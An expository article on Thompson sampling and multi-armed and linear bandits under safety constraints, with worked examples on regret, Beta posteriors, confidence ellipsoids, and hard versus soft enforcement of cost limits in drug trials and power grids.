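# Thompson sampling for bandits with safety constraints

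## What are a bandit, regret and Thompson sampling?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one action in each of T rounds and receives a random reward from it, but does not see the rewards the other actions would have given. Each action has a fixed average reward, which the learner does not know at the start. For example, a website might choose which advertisement to show each visitor, or a doctor might choose which of two treatments to give each patient. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and researchers call an action from a finite list an arm.

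Thompson sampling is one rule for making these choices. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown averages, draws one set of values from it at random, and plays whichever action would be best if those values were correct. The draw is called a posterior sample because "posterior" is the usual word for beliefs updated with data. The idea goes back to *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), in which William R. Thompson of Yale's pathology department saw no objection to using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action" when the action cannot wait for more. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academics then largely ignored the method for some eighty years, until experiments showed how well it performs. Companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it. Safety constraints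 add a second unknown, a cost that has to stay below a limit, but the constrained methods start from the unconstrained problem.

The usual measure of success is regret, the total expected reward that the learner loses compared with always playing the best arm. If the best arm succeeds 60% of the time and another arm 40%, each play of the other arm adds 0.2 to the regret, whether or not that play succeeds. Some regret is unavoidable because the learner can't identify the best arm without trying the others, so what matters is how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret is proportional to √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, whereas if it is proportional to T, the average loss stays the same.

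The greedy rule, which always plays the arm with the best estimate so far, fails this test. Russo and colleagues simulated it on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the first two plays are of the 0.7 arm and both succeed. The other arms still have their starting estimate of 0.5, so the learner keeps playing the 0.7 arm. Its estimate settles near 0.7, and the learner never tries the others. Over ten thousand simulations of a thousand rounds each, the average regret per round approached zero for Thompson sampling but not for the greedy rule.

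### A worked example with two arms

In an example from the same tutorial, arm A has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 plays and arm B in 2 of 5. The learner represents its beliefs about each success rate with a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which is flat and represents no information, each success adds 1 to the first parameter and each failure adds 1 to the second. Arm A therefore has Beta(601, 401), a narrow peak at 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Arm B has Beta(3, 4), a much wider distribution with mean 0.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.17.

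In each round the learner draws one number from each curve, plays the arm with the larger number, observes a success or a failure, and updates that arm's curve. To see how often B wins, treat A's draw as 0.6, since it hardly ever strays far from there. The chance that a Beta(3, 4) draw exceeds 0.6 equals the chance of at most two heads in six tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which is 0.004 + 0.037 + 0.138, or about 0.18. So the learner plays B in roughly 18% of rounds and A in 82%, and these are also the probabilities, given the data, that each arm is the better one. (The tutorial reports the same percentages but gives B's parameters as 4 and 6, which would make it about 10%. The counts imply 3 and 4.)

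Russo and colleagues stress that the draw is a plausible success rate, not a plausible next outcome. The Beta curve narrows with every play, but a simulated coin toss stays just as random after a million observations, so a learner who compared simulated tosses would never stop playing the worse arm.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule uses a bonus where Thompson sampling uses a draw. After t rounds in total, an arm with n plays gets the score

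success rate + √(2 ln t / n)

and the learner plays the arm with the highest score. On the counts above, A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.40 + 1.66 = 2.06. No success rate can be 2.06, of course. With five observations the bound rules nothing out, and the learner plays B for certain. UCB is the standard example of an optimistic method, one that acts on the most favourable parameters still consistent with the data.

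Both rules have an exploration incentive, which is whatever makes a method favour uncertain actions. In UCB it is the bonus √(2 ln t / n), and in Thompson sampling it is the spread of the posterior sample. Both shrink as an action is played more, but at different speeds. If B kept succeeding 40% of the time, UCB would not return to A until B had about 140 plays, whereas Thompson sampling would have only about a 4% chance of choosing B after 8 successes in 20 plays. This doesn't settle which rule is better, because if B's true rate were 0.65, UCB would probably reveal this sooner by playing B in every round.

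A common fix for the greedy rule is to play a uniformly random arm some small fraction of the time, but Thompson sampling explores more selectively. The tutorial's example has a third arm, with 400 successes in 1,000 plays, which is almost certainly worse than A. Uniform exploration tries that arm as often as it tries B. Thompson sampling almost never plays it, because a draw from the third arm's narrow curve has next to no chance of beating a draw from A's.

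Thompson defended the rule as fair because it makes two errors equally likely. Let P be the probability, given the data, that the first treatment is better. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) proposes giving the first treatment to a proportion P of patients. The risk of wrongly assigning the first treatment is then P(1 − P), the risk of wrongly assigning the second is the same, and the total is 2P(1 − P). With P = 0.82, the total is about 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the greedy rule, which gives everyone the treatment that looks better. Thompson's rule therefore makes more mistakes in the current round, and its advantage comes entirely in later rounds, from the information gained in the extra trials.

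Thompson also found a way to run the rule without computing P. He put ball bearings in a cardboard box, bright ones for the first treatment and dulled ones for the second. Each treatment had one more ball than the number of times it had been tried. He shuffled the balls into a line and read from the left. If the first treatment had r failures and the second r′, he used the first whenever r + 1 bright balls appeared before r′ + 1 dull ones, which happens with probability exactly P. With 3 failures and 2 successes against a single failure, this probability is 9/14. He made four runs of forty trials with one treatment that always failed and one that failed half the time, and the worse one was used 5, 9, 7 and 5 times. When the failure rates were closer, at 3/4 and 1/2, the worse treatment got 23 and 14 of a hundred trials in two runs. These experiments are tiny, but they fit the expected pattern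 that the learner takes longer to tell the arms apart when the difference between them is smaller.

Much later, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), by Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal, proved that the method's expected regret is at most of order √(NT ln T) for N arms over T rounds.

### The linear bandit

Keeping a separate belief about each arm is impractical when there are thousands of arms, or a continuum such as all mixtures of several drugs. In a linear bandit, each arm, or action, is a vector x of d known numbers. Its reward is θᵀx plus noise, where θ is a vector of d unknown numbers common to all actions. Playing one action therefore gives the learner information about many others.

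The learner estimates θ by regularised least squares. After rounds 1 to t − 1, with actions x_i and rewards r_i, it computes

V_t = λI + Σ x_i x_iᵀ  and  θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_i r_i.

The data matrix V_t records how much the learner has explored in each direction. The constant λ > 0 keeps it invertible and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, assume that actions have length at most 1, that θ has length at most a known S, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation R. A standard result then puts θ, with probability at least 1 − δ, inside the confidence ellipsoid

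(θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t²,  where β_t = R√(d ln(1 + t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + S√λ.

The ellipsoid is thin in directions that the learner has tried often and long in the others. The predicted reward of any action x is therefore off by at most β_t s_t(x), where s_t(x) = √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x) is the uncertainty of that action. If the actions are the d coordinate directions, s_t(x) is 1/√(λ + n) for an action played n times, which matches the 1/√n in the two-armed UCB bonus except for the added λ. The linear optimistic method plays the action with the largest θ̂_tᵀx + β_t s_t(x).

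Nearly every regret proof for linear bandits rests on one fact: the uncertainties of the actions actually played add up to something of order √T, up to a logarithm, and not T. The reason is that uncertainty uses itself up. Playing x_t multiplies the determinant of V_t by exactly 1 + s_t(x_t)², so an uncertain action makes the determinant jump. But actions of length at most 1 can't increase the determinant without limit. Over T rounds its logarithm rises by no more than d ln(1 + T/λ). For λ ≥ 1 each squared uncertainty is at most twice the rise in the logarithm that it causes, so the squares sum to at most 2d ln(1 + T/λ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the plain sum:

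Σ s_t(x_t) ≤ √(2dT ln(1 + T/λ)).

With d = 2 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is about 607 after ten thousand rounds and about 7,430 after a million, so the bound on total uncertainty is only about 12 times as large for 100 times as many rounds.

The bound holds for any sequence of actions, including a foolish one, which is also its weakness. A learner who repeats one action forever soon predicts that action's reward very well and, as Abeille and Lazaric point out, still knows little about θ in every other direction. They therefore split the regret in two. Write J(θ) for the reward of the best action if θ were the truth, and θ̃_t for the parameter that the learner acts on in round t. The regret is

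Σ [J(θ) − J(θ̃_t)] + Σ [θ̃_tᵀx_t − θᵀx_t].

The second sum is the prediction error on the actions played, which the √T bound limits. The first sum is large if the learner keeps acting on parameters that undervalue what is achievable. An optimistic method acts on the most favourable point in the ellipsoid, so it never undervalues what is achievable while the ellipsoid contains the true parameters. Thompson sampling has no such guarantee in any single round, so its noise must be chosen to compensate.

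### How much noise the draw needs

Linear Thompson sampling acts on

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t

and plays the action that maximises θ̃_tᵀx. Here η_t is a fresh random vector, for instance d independent standard Gaussians. The factor V_t^(−1/2) stretches it along the directions that the learner has explored least, which is where the exploration incentive sits. Abeille and Lazaric show that η need not come from any Bayesian posterior. It has to meet two demands.

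The draw must stay close to the estimate, or the learner would act on parameters that the data don't support and the second sum would become too large. The concentration condition therefore requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the length of η is at most √(cd ln(c′d/δ)) for some constants c and c′. Standard Gaussian noise satisfies this condition with c = c′ = 2.

The draw must also be optimistic with at least some constant probability. The anti-concentration condition ensures this by requiring a fixed p > 0 such that, for every unit vector u, uᵀη ≥ 1 with probability at least p. The confidence ellipsoid is the set of points θ̃_t can reach when η has length at most 1, and J is highest over the ellipsoid at a boundary point, where η has length exactly 1. Because J is convex, any η beyond the plane tangent to the unit ball at that η gives a J at least as high as this maximum, and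 so at least as high as J at the true parameter. Gaussian noise lands beyond the plane with probability about 16% in any dimension.

An optimistic draw every few rounds is enough because the action it selects reduces uncertainty in exactly the directions on which J depends, which limits the loss in the non-optimistic rounds that follow. If optimistic draws occur with probability p, the average wait between them is 1/p rounds, and the first sum is of order √T/p. Without optimistic draws, the argument only gives a regret bound proportional to T.

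The two demands conflict. Noise drawn uniformly from the unit ball would keep every θ̃_t inside the confidence ellipsoid, but it would have no chance of passing the plane. The noise scale, the size of the perturbation relative to the width of the confidence region, therefore has to be about √d, which makes the regret bound of linear Thompson sampling larger than that of optimistic methods by a factor of √d. (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) found in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* that the threshold of 1 rises further under unknown safety limits.) Abeille and Lazaric suspected that √d might be more than the method needs, but left the question open. Some draws that are not optimistic, even very pessimistic ones, also lead to informative actions, and their proof does not take these into account.

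### Bayesian and frequentist regret

Regret bounds can be Bayesian or frequentist. Bayesian regret is the average regret when θ is drawn from the prior, the distribution that describes the learner's beliefs before any data. Frequentist regret is the regret for one fixed θ, and a frequentist bound must hold for every θ that the assumptions allow. A method could do badly on a value of θ that has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and this would add little to its Bayesian regret.

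The Bayesian version is much easier to prove for Thompson sampling. If the prior is correct and the learner samples from the exact posterior, then θ̃_t and θ have the same distribution given the data so far. J(θ) and J(θ̃_t) are therefore equal on average, so the first sum in the regret has expectation zero and the learner doesn't need to inflate the noise to ensure optimism.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved the first frequentist bound for the linear case, of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms. It holds even when the available actions change from round to round in response to the learner's past choices. They use a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian model of the rewards only to design the algorithm, and the bound doesn't require either to be correct. To get this bound, they sample from a wider distribution than the ordinary posterior.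 It is a Gaussian centred on the estimate with covariance v²V_t⁻¹ (taking λ = 1), where v = R√(9d ln(T/δ)). An ordinary posterior for noise of standard deviation R would have v = R. For ten dimensions, ten thousand rounds and δ = 0.05, their distribution is about 33 times as wide.

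## What can a safety constraint demand?

The regret bounds above assume that the learner can try any action, because a poor choice only reduces reward. A safety constraint limits a second quantity that depends on the action, such as the severity of a side effect. The learner is given the limit but not the quantity's value for each action, so it can't tell at the start which actions are safe.

In a linear bandit with m safety constraints, an action x has expected costs Φx, where Φ is an unknown matrix with one row for each constraint. The action is safe if no entry of Φx exceeds the corresponding entry of the limit c. With a single constraint, the expected cost is μᵀx for an unknown vector μ. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses a trial of drug cocktails as its main example. The entries of x are the doses, θᵀx is the cocktail's effectiveness,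 and each entry of Φx is the harm to one system of the body, such as the drop in a liver-function score. Medical experts set the corresponding entry of c to the largest drop they consider safe.

The limit usually applies to the expected cost, not to individual outcomes. If a treatment causes a side effect in 25% of patients and the limit is 30%, giving the treatment doesn't violate the constraint, even when a patient has the side effect. Limiting each patient's actual outcome would be a different problem.

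There are four main kinds of safety constraint. Two set a limit in every round. Under hard enforcement the learner must never exceed the limit, and under soft enforcement it may do so as long as the violations stay small overall. The other two apply to running totals. A budget caps the cost of the whole run, and a baseline constraint requires the learner to earn nearly as much as some existing policy would have.

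### When cautious rounds pay for a dangerous one

A budget limits total cost, while a per-round limit applies to each round separately. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives an example with two arms. Arm A has an expected reward of 1/2 and no cost, and arm B has an expected reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Suppose the limit is 1/3 per round and the learner plays A, A and then B. Relative to the limit, the three costs are −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3, which sum to zero. This sequence satisfies the budget because the first two rounds offset the third, but it violates the per-round limit because the third round is 2/3 over.

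The violation total captures the per-round view:

violation total = Σ_t max_i [(Φx_t − c)_i]₊

Here [z]₊, the positive part, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The violation total adds up the excess on the worst constraint in each round, with safe rounds counting as zero, so it is 2/3 for A, A, B. A budget instead limits max_i Σ_t (Φx_t − c)_i, where safe rounds count as negative amounts and offset the excess.

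Regret needs the same treatment:

regret = Σ_t [θᵀx* − θᵀx_t]₊

where x* is the best safe action. An unsafe action can earn more than x*, and without the positive part this would count in the learner's favour. In the example x* is A, so each play of B would contribute −1/2. A learner who played B in 100 of 300 rounds and A in the rest would have a regret of −50, apparently better than perfect. With the positive part, its regret is 0 and its violation total is about 67. Under hard enforcement the positive part changes nothing in the regret, because the learner plays only safe actions and none of them earns more than x*.

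Over 300 rounds, the best plan under the budget is to play B 100 times, for a total reward of 200. The best plan under the per-round limit is to play A every time, for 150. A learner with low regret under the budget therefore has to play B in about a third of the rounds, however long the run. That is acceptable if the cost is money, but not in a clinical trial. Chen and colleagues point out that alternating between placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good, because the patients who receive the placebo are not the ones who suffer the harm.

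Randomisation can also let safe choices offset unsafe ones. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) studies per-round limits on the chosen action, as well as a relaxed version that limits only the average cost over the learner's random choice in each round. Playing B with probability 1/3 in every round satisfies the relaxed version but still exposes about a third of the patients to B. Pacchiano and colleagues defend the relaxed version by arguing that limits on each action often make the learner too conservative. Their argument is more convincing for a company that cares about its overall rate of lost customers than for a trial in which each patient bears the risk alone. Thompson sampling also chooses actions at random, but under an ordinary per-round limit each action it chooses must be safe by itself.

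### Budgets and baselines

A budget suits problems where actions use up a resource. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a problem in which the learner starts with a fixed amount of each resource, and play stops as soon as consumption exceeds one of the budgets. The learner can always choose a null arm, which earns nothing and consumes only time.

A budget for the whole run doesn't restrict when the learner uses it. With 300 rounds and a budget of 100, the learner could play B in each of the first 100 rounds. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) rules this out by requiring that total consumption be at most ct after every round t. With c = 1/3, the learner can't play B before round 3. One of the paper's examples is a satellite with a solar-charged battery. The satellite can save energy for a demanding task, but it can't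 use energy it hasn't yet collected. Similarly, the learner can still offset high-consumption rounds with low-consumption ones, but only if it plays the low-consumption rounds first.

A baseline constraint has no separate cost and instead limits how much reward the learner may lose while it explores. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of a company's web traffic, provided that the losses stay below a threshold. If the company's current policy has an expected reward of b_i in round i, the algorithm must satisfy

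Σ_{i≤t} θᵀx_i ≥ (1 − α) Σ_{i≤t} b_i  for every t,

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the manager is willing to give up. Suppose the current policy earns 0.5 per round and α is 10%. After 100 rounds the baseline would have earned 50, so the learner needs at least 45. It could have spent ten rounds on actions that turned out to be worthless, as long as it matched the baseline in the other ninety.

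Under budgets and baseline constraints, the actions a learner may take next depend on its past actions, but under a per-round limit, an unsafe action stays unsafe after any number of cautious rounds.

The baseline constraint can also apply to each round separately. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires an expected reward of at least b in every round, where b is somewhat below the baseline's reward b₀. The paper describes the difference b₀ − b as an exploration budget, but the learner can't carry unused budget into later rounds. With b₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.45, the learner may not play a worthless action even once. In a linear problem, however, it can play a mixture of 90% baseline treatment and 10% untested treatment, which earns 0.45 even if the untested treatment has no effect. A learner who meets this requirement in every round also meets the cumulative constraint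 with α = 10%, but the learner who spent ten rounds on worthless actions would violate the per-round requirement ten times.

### Hard and soft enforcement

Under hard enforcement, the total violation must be zero with high probability. This probability covers all rounds together, so it isn't enough for each round to be safe with probability 95%.

Power grids are a natural case for a strict limit in every round, because staying well within the limits one day doesn't make up for overloading a line the next. *Constrained Thompson Sampling for Real-Time Electricity Pricing with Grid Reliability Constraints* (Tucker, Moradipari and Alizadeh, 2019) studies an electricity aggregator, a company that broadcasts prices each day to shift its customers' demand. Voltages and power flows have to stay within their limits every day, including the early days when the aggregator knows little about how customers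 respond to prices. Tucker and colleagues still allow a small probability of exceeding each limit, and rely on protective relays on the few days when this happens.

Soft enforcement requires only that the violation total grow more slowly than T, so that the average excess per round shrinks towards zero, as with regret. The total doesn't determine how many rounds were unsafe. A total of 100 after 10,000 rounds could mean that every round was 0.01 over the limit, or that 100 rounds were each over by 1.

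This ambiguity matters less with a finite list of arms, because each unsafe arm exceeds the limit by a fixed amount, so a small total violation means few unsafe rounds. With a continuum of doses, the learner can slightly exceed the limit in almost every round and still satisfy soft enforcement.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for accepting soft enforcement in the linear case. First, limits are rarely sharp. A liver-function score slightly beyond the limit has practically the same effect on the patient as one at the limit, and engineers build wide safety factors into their designs. Second, the limit applies to a mean. Some patients react badly even to a cocktail that is safe on average, and as long as extreme reactions are rare, a slightly higher mean adds few such cases.

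Both reasons support allowing small violations, but soft enforcement also allows large ones if they are rare enough. Chen and colleagues accept this, arguing that occasional large violations are fine for the long-run operation of a system. That may be true of a website, but in a drug trial the large violations are likely to come early, when the learner knows least, and the patients who suffer them don't benefit if the learner does better later.

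### What the learner must know in advance

Hard enforcement applies from the first round, before the learner has any data, so the learner must know a safe action in advance. Pacchiano and colleagues call this assumption "absolutely necessary" and suggest that a company could use its current strategy, whose cost and reward it already knows. Moradipari and colleagues assume that the zero vector is among the actions. In the drug example, this means giving no drug, which has zero cost whatever μ is.

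A bound on the unknown parameters can also supply safe actions. If the constraint is μᵀx ≤ c and the length of μ is at most S, then every action x of length up to c/S is safe, because μᵀx is at most S times the length of x. With S = 1 and c = 0.2, the learner can start with any action of length 0.2 or less. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) constructs its initial safe set this way. This set is usually much smaller than the true safe set, because it contains only actions that are safe for every μ within the bound.

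It also matters how far the known safe action is from the limit. The safety margin of a safe action is

Γ(x) = min_i (c − Φx)_i,

the distance to the limit at the tightest constraint. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.5 and an action costs 0.1 and 0.45, the distances are 0.2 and 0.05, and the safety margin is 0.05. A learner under hard enforcement explores by moving away from the known safe action a little at a time. If that action has a safety margin of zero, even the smallest step might violate the constraint, so the learner can't explore safely in every direction.

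Soft enforcement only requires that some safe action exists. It doesn't have to be known in advance, because the learner can find out which actions are safe by trying them. Chen and colleagues note that a clinical trial can guarantee a safe action by including a placebo with no reward and no risk.

Some methods for soft enforcement need slightly more: at least one action must have a positive safety margin. This is Slater's condition, a standard assumption in optimisation, and the learner doesn't have to know which action satisfies it. Suppose one constraint requires a dose x of at most 0.5 and another requires at least 0.5. The dose 0.5 is safe, but its margin is zero, so Slater's condition fails. In the linear notation, the costs are x and −x and the limits are 0.5 and −0.5. If the learner estimates the two coefficients as 1.02 and −0.98 instead of 1 and −1, the constraints appear to require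 a dose of at most about 0.49 and at least about 0.51. No dose satisfies both, so a method that picks the best action under its current estimates can't pick one. A positive margin prevents this once the estimates are accurate enough.

The assumptions a learner needs therefore depend on the algorithm as well as on the type of enforcement. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) propose three methods. One needs a known safe action, another needs Slater's condition, and the third needs only that a safe action exists. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025) study a similar contrast between an optimistic and a pessimistic algorithm for a film platform that must guarantee each content provider a minimum average revenue. Only the pessimistic algorithm needs a positive margin, because it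 uses deliberately low revenue estimates, which would fall short of the guarantees if the true revenues could only just meet them.

### What the learner observes

Most of these methods assume that after each action the learner observes a noisy measurement of every cost,

s_t = Φx_t + noise,

along with the noisy reward. In the drug trial, doctors measure both the patient's improvement and the change in liver function. The learner can then estimate each row of Φ by the same least-squares method that it uses for θ, with the same data matrix V_t, and put a confidence ellipsoid around each estimate. The budget literature makes a similar assumption: in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020), the learner observes how much of each resource it has consumed in each round.

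The learner can sometimes manage without measuring the constrained quantity directly. Amani and colleagues assume that the learner never observes this quantity, but that it equals μᵀBx for action x, where B is a known matrix and μ is the unknown vector that also determines the losses the learner observes. By learning about the losses, the learner therefore also learns which actions are safe. Similarly, the electricity aggregator observes its customers' total consumption and can use it to calculate the voltage and power flow.

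Immediate feedback is a less realistic assumption for some online services. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a recommendation that attracts a click but makes the customer less likely to return to the website. The company sees the click at once but may take weeks to find out whether the customer has left, and by then the algorithm will have made many more recommendations of the same kind.

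## How do optimistic methods explore under unknown constraints?

Without constraints, an optimistic learner plays the action with the largest θ̂_tᵀx + β_t s_t(x), the highest reward consistent with the data. When the cost vector μ is unknown, the learner can either assume the worst about cost and play only actions that are certainly safe, or assume the best and play any action that might be safe. Assuming the worst gives hard enforcement but interferes with exploration, and researchers have found several ways to fix this. Assuming the best doesn't interfere with exploration, but it gives only soft enforcement and makes the choice of action very hard to compute.

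### The pessimistic safe set

Suppose there is one constraint, μᵀx ≤ c, and the learner has a least-squares estimate μ̂_t with a confidence ellipsoid around it. As with rewards, the predicted cost of x is off by at most β_t s_t(x), and one point of the ellipsoid reaches this bound. The highest plausible cost of x is therefore μ̂_tᵀx + β_t s_t(x). The pessimistic safe set contains the actions for which

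μ̂_tᵀx + β_t s_t(x) ≤ c.

With several constraints, an action must pass this test for every row of Φ. With high probability, the ellipsoids contain the true parameters in all rounds, so a learner that chooses only actions that pass achieves hard enforcement.

The obvious method is to play the action in this set with the highest optimistic reward, but it can get stuck on a suboptimal action. Suppose a trial gives each patient either drug A or drug B, at any dose from 0 to 1, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.25. A full dose of A has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, and the learner has used A so often that it knows these values almost exactly. Drug B has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.5 per unit dose, so the best safe action is B at dose 0.5, with a reward of 0.5. The learner's estimates for B happen to be correct, but it has so little data on B that each could be off by 0.5 per unit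 dose.

The highest plausible cost of B is then 1 per unit dose, which limits the dose to 0.25. At that dose, B's optimistic reward is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, less than A's 0.4. The learner therefore plays A, learns nothing about B, and faces the same comparison in the next round. It loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

More uncertainty makes this worse. If B's values could be off by 1 per unit dose, the largest dose certain to be safe would be 0.167, and B's optimistic reward would be 0.333. Uncertainty raises the reward B might have per unit dose but lowers the permitted dose proportionally more, so it discourages exploring B, whereas uncertainty usually encourages exploration.

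Ordinary optimistic methods never underestimate the best achievable reward, but only because the best action x* is always available to the learner. Under unknown constraints, x* may lie outside the pessimistic safe set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". This exclusion is common because the most effective dose is often the largest one the limit permits. If the cost of x* is exactly the limit c, any uncertainty about that cost will almost always put its highest plausible value above c.

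### Exploring before optimising

Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound), the method of Amani and colleagues, adds an initial exploration phase of T′ rounds, in which the learner plays random actions from a small set. The bound on the length of μ guarantees that these actions are safe. The learner then chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward within the pessimistic safe set.

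The random actions reduce uncertainty in every direction, including directions that look unrewarding. With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of V_t after this phase is at least λ + λ₋T′/2, where λ₋ measures how much the random actions vary in the direction where they vary least. An action of length 1 therefore has uncertainty at most 1/√(λ + λ₋T′/2).

The estimated cost of x* is at most β_t s_t(x*) above its true cost, and the pessimistic test adds the same amount again. The set is therefore certain to contain x* once 2β_t s_t(x*) is at most the safety margin of x*. If this margin is Γ > 0, about 8β_T²/(λ₋Γ²) rounds of exploration are enough to ensure this, taking the known matrix B in the constraint as the identity. This number grows only logarithmically with T, so the total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, as it is without constraints.

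However, the constant can be large. In ten dimensions, random actions of length 0.25 give λ₋ = 0.25²/10 = 0.00625. With a margin of 0.1, the exploration phase lasts about 128,000 β_T² rounds. The learner also has to know Γ, or a lower bound on it, to decide when to stop. Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates the margin during exploration and stops early if it can, but they don't analyze its regret separately.

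If the constraint binds, so that x* costs exactly c, no reasonable amount of exploration brings x* into the set. The learner can only get close to it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, exploration costs up to T′ in regret, and afterwards the learner loses about 1/√T′ per round because its safe set is too small. The total is

T′ + T/√T′,

and the two terms balance at T′ = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means 10,000 rounds of exploration and a further loss of about 10,000, whereas √T is only 1,000. Amani and colleagues left open whether any method could improve on T^(2/3) in their setting, where the learner never observes the cost.

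### A larger bonus

Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the exploration phase by multiplying the reward bonus by a constant κ while leaving the safety test unchanged. The learner plays the action that maximizes θ̂_tᵀx + κβ_t s_t(x) over the pessimistic safe set. A large enough κ makes up for the absence of x* from that set.

Their argument uses mixtures of x* and the known safe action x₀, whose reward r₀ and safety margin Γ the learner also knows. Let γ be the largest share of x* for which the mixture γx* + (1 − γ)x₀ passes the safety test, and write u for β_t s_t(x*). The highest plausible cost of x* is at most c + 2u, and x₀ has a known cost of c − Γ. A mixture with share γ therefore has a highest plausible cost of at most c − Γ + γ(Γ + 2u), and this stays within the limit for

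γ = Γ/(Γ + 2u).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so mixing in x₀ lowers the reward by at most (1 − γ)(1 − r₀). One unit of the bonus covers the possible error in the reward estimate, which leaves about γ(κ − 1)u to cover this loss. Since (1 − γ)/γ is at most 2u/Γ, it is enough to choose

κ = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/Γ.

The uncertainty u has cancelled out, so one constant works in every round. The mixture's score is then at least the true reward of x*, and the learner plays an action that scores at least as high as the mixture.

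In the two-drug example, x₀ is no treatment, with r₀ = 0 and Γ = 0.25, so κ = 9. Drug B at dose 0.25 now scores 0.25 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.375, above A's 0.4, so the learner tries B. A factor of 2 would be enough here because the estimates happen to be correct, but the formula gives a larger one because it has to cover the worst errors and the largest possible difference in reward.

The resulting regret bound is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/Γ)d√T up to logarithms, even if the constraint binds. Learning is therefore easier when the safe action has a high reward r₀ and a wide margin Γ. In one passage, Pacchiano and colleagues write that a smaller ratio (1 − r₀)/Γ makes learning harder, but their bound implies the opposite. Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable, because they also prove that, over a long enough run, every method has a regret of at least (1 − r₀)/(21Γ²) on some problem. For r₀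 = 0.5 and Γ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 240.

The argument also requires the action set to be star-convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from x₀ to every other action. A trial with adjustable doses has this property, but a list of unrelated arms doesn't. Playing a safe arm gives no information about another arm's cost, and the other arm can't be tried in a small amount first. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that hard enforcement is impossible for ordinary multi-armed bandits.

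### Choosing a direction first

A fixed κ has to cover the worst case in every round. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, replace it with a method that adjusts to the data. They take the zero vector as the known safe action and treat the problem as choosing a direction, such as which drug to give. Once the learner has chosen a direction with positive reward, the best action in that direction is the largest safe one.

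The learner first considers every action that might be safe, that is, every x with

μ̂_tᵀx − β_t s_t(x) ≤ c.

Among the actions that might be safe, the learner finds the action x̃ with the highest optimistic reward. Since x̃ may be unsafe, the learner shrinks it towards zero until it is certainly safe, then plays the result. In the example, B's cost per unit dose could be as low as 0, so a full dose might be safe. Its optimistic reward is 1.5, the highest available, so the learner chooses B and reduces the dose to 0.25.

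Shrinking reduces the reward by an amount that depends on the uncertainty. Because x̃ might be safe, its highest plausible cost is at most c + 2β_t s_t(x̃), so the learner can keep at least a fraction c/(c + 2β_t s_t(x̃)) of x̃. The fraction it gives up is therefore at most 2β_t s_t(x_t)/c, where x_t is the action it plays. The uncertainties of the played actions sum to order √T, so the total loss from shrinking does too. The full regret bound is of order d√T/c up to logarithms.

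Hutchinson and colleagues compare this bound with the bound for an enlarged bonus. In their setting, κ = 1 + 2S/c is enough for the enlarged bonus, where S is the assumed maximum length of θ. Directional optimism has the smaller bound when S is a loose guess and the assumed maximum length of μ is close to c.

They also show that if the best direction beats every other by a fixed amount, the learner chooses a wrong one in only about log² T rounds. Regret can still grow like √T, because the learner must keep refining its estimate of how far it can safely go in the right direction.

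### Optimism about reward and safety

All of these methods need a known safe action with a positive margin, and "no treatment" doesn't always qualify. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) describes treatments in which any dose of one compound must come with a proportional dose of a second one that controls its side effects. The constraint then has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving neither compound makes the left side exactly 0, which satisfies the constraint but leaves no margin.

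Their method, DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection), doesn't need a known safe action. The learner may play x if at least one plausible cost matrix makes it safe, and it plays the action with the highest optimistic reward among these. The permitted set contains the whole true safe set with high probability, so x* is always available and the ordinary bonus is enough. (Chen and colleagues had already applied the idea to a finite list of arms.)

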